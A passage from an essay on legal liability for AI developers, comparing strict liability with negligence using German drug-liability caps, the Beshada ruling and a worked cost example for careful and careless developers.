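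In return, the legislators limited what companies could lose. Under the version of the Act in force in 2023, a company owed at most €600,000 in a lump sum for one person and €120 million for everyone injured by the same drug. Companies also had to arrange insurance or a bank guarantee. The cap makes an unknown risk easier to insure and weakens the objection that the law asks too much of a blameless company. But if a drug seriously injured 1,000 people, €120 million would provide an average of only €120,000 each.

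Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) reports that in Germany the Medicinal Products Act covers drugs, while the Product Liability Act covers medical devices. A patient whose heart failed because of an undiscoverable side effect of a pill could therefore recover damages, while one whose heart implant had an undiscoverable defect might not. This difference owes more to the history of thalidomide than to any principle about ignorance, but it shows that a legislature can deny a single industry the defense that no one could have known. Companies still sell medicines in Germany, although that is little evidence of how an uncapped rule would affect AI developers.

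### Careful and careless developers

The critics who objected to comparing AI with blasting argued that strict liability is unfair because it makes a developer pay however careful it was, even though nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. They pointed to discrimination law, which usually lets an employer justify a policy that happens to disadvantage one group. But that defence determines whether the employer may keep the policy, whereas strict liability lets a developer keep running its model and only requires it to pay for the injuries the model causes.

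Careful developers would also usually pay less. Suppose known hazards cause $2 million of harm a year at a careful developer and $10 million at a careless one, and a hazard nobody has identified causes another $3 million at each. Under strict liability, the careful developer pays $5 million and the careless one pays $13 million. The $8 million difference is the harm that care prevented. The complaint is accurate for the remaining $3 million, because care doesn't reduce that amount unless the developer's general precautions happen to work against the unknown hazard.

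Other parts of the law can distinguish reckless developers from careful ones. A reckless developer may owe punitive damages or face prosecution, and an insurer may charge it more. Victims who want a court to find that a company behaved badly can still sue for negligence. Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a critic's account of *Beshada*, describes a New Jersey claimant who gave up the benefit of that ruling to seek punitive damages from an asbestos manufacturer. The jury heard evidence about what the manufacturer had known and found in the manufacturer's favour. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages without recklessness would weaken this answer.

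Negligence law can also treat careful and careless developers alike. If two developers skip the same essential test and only one of their models hurts somebody, the other developer pays nothing, just like a competitor that ran the test. Any rule that imposes liability only after an injury leaves something to luck, and people who find that unfair have a reason to prefer regulation that penalises skipping the test, whether or not anyone is hurt.

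Legislators could preserve some advantage for careful developers by capping liability only when a developer proves that nobody could have discovered the danger. The heart-implant patient would then recover compensation for part of her loss without proving fault. But the court would have to hold a trial on what science could have revealed, which the judges in *Beshada* wanted to avoid.
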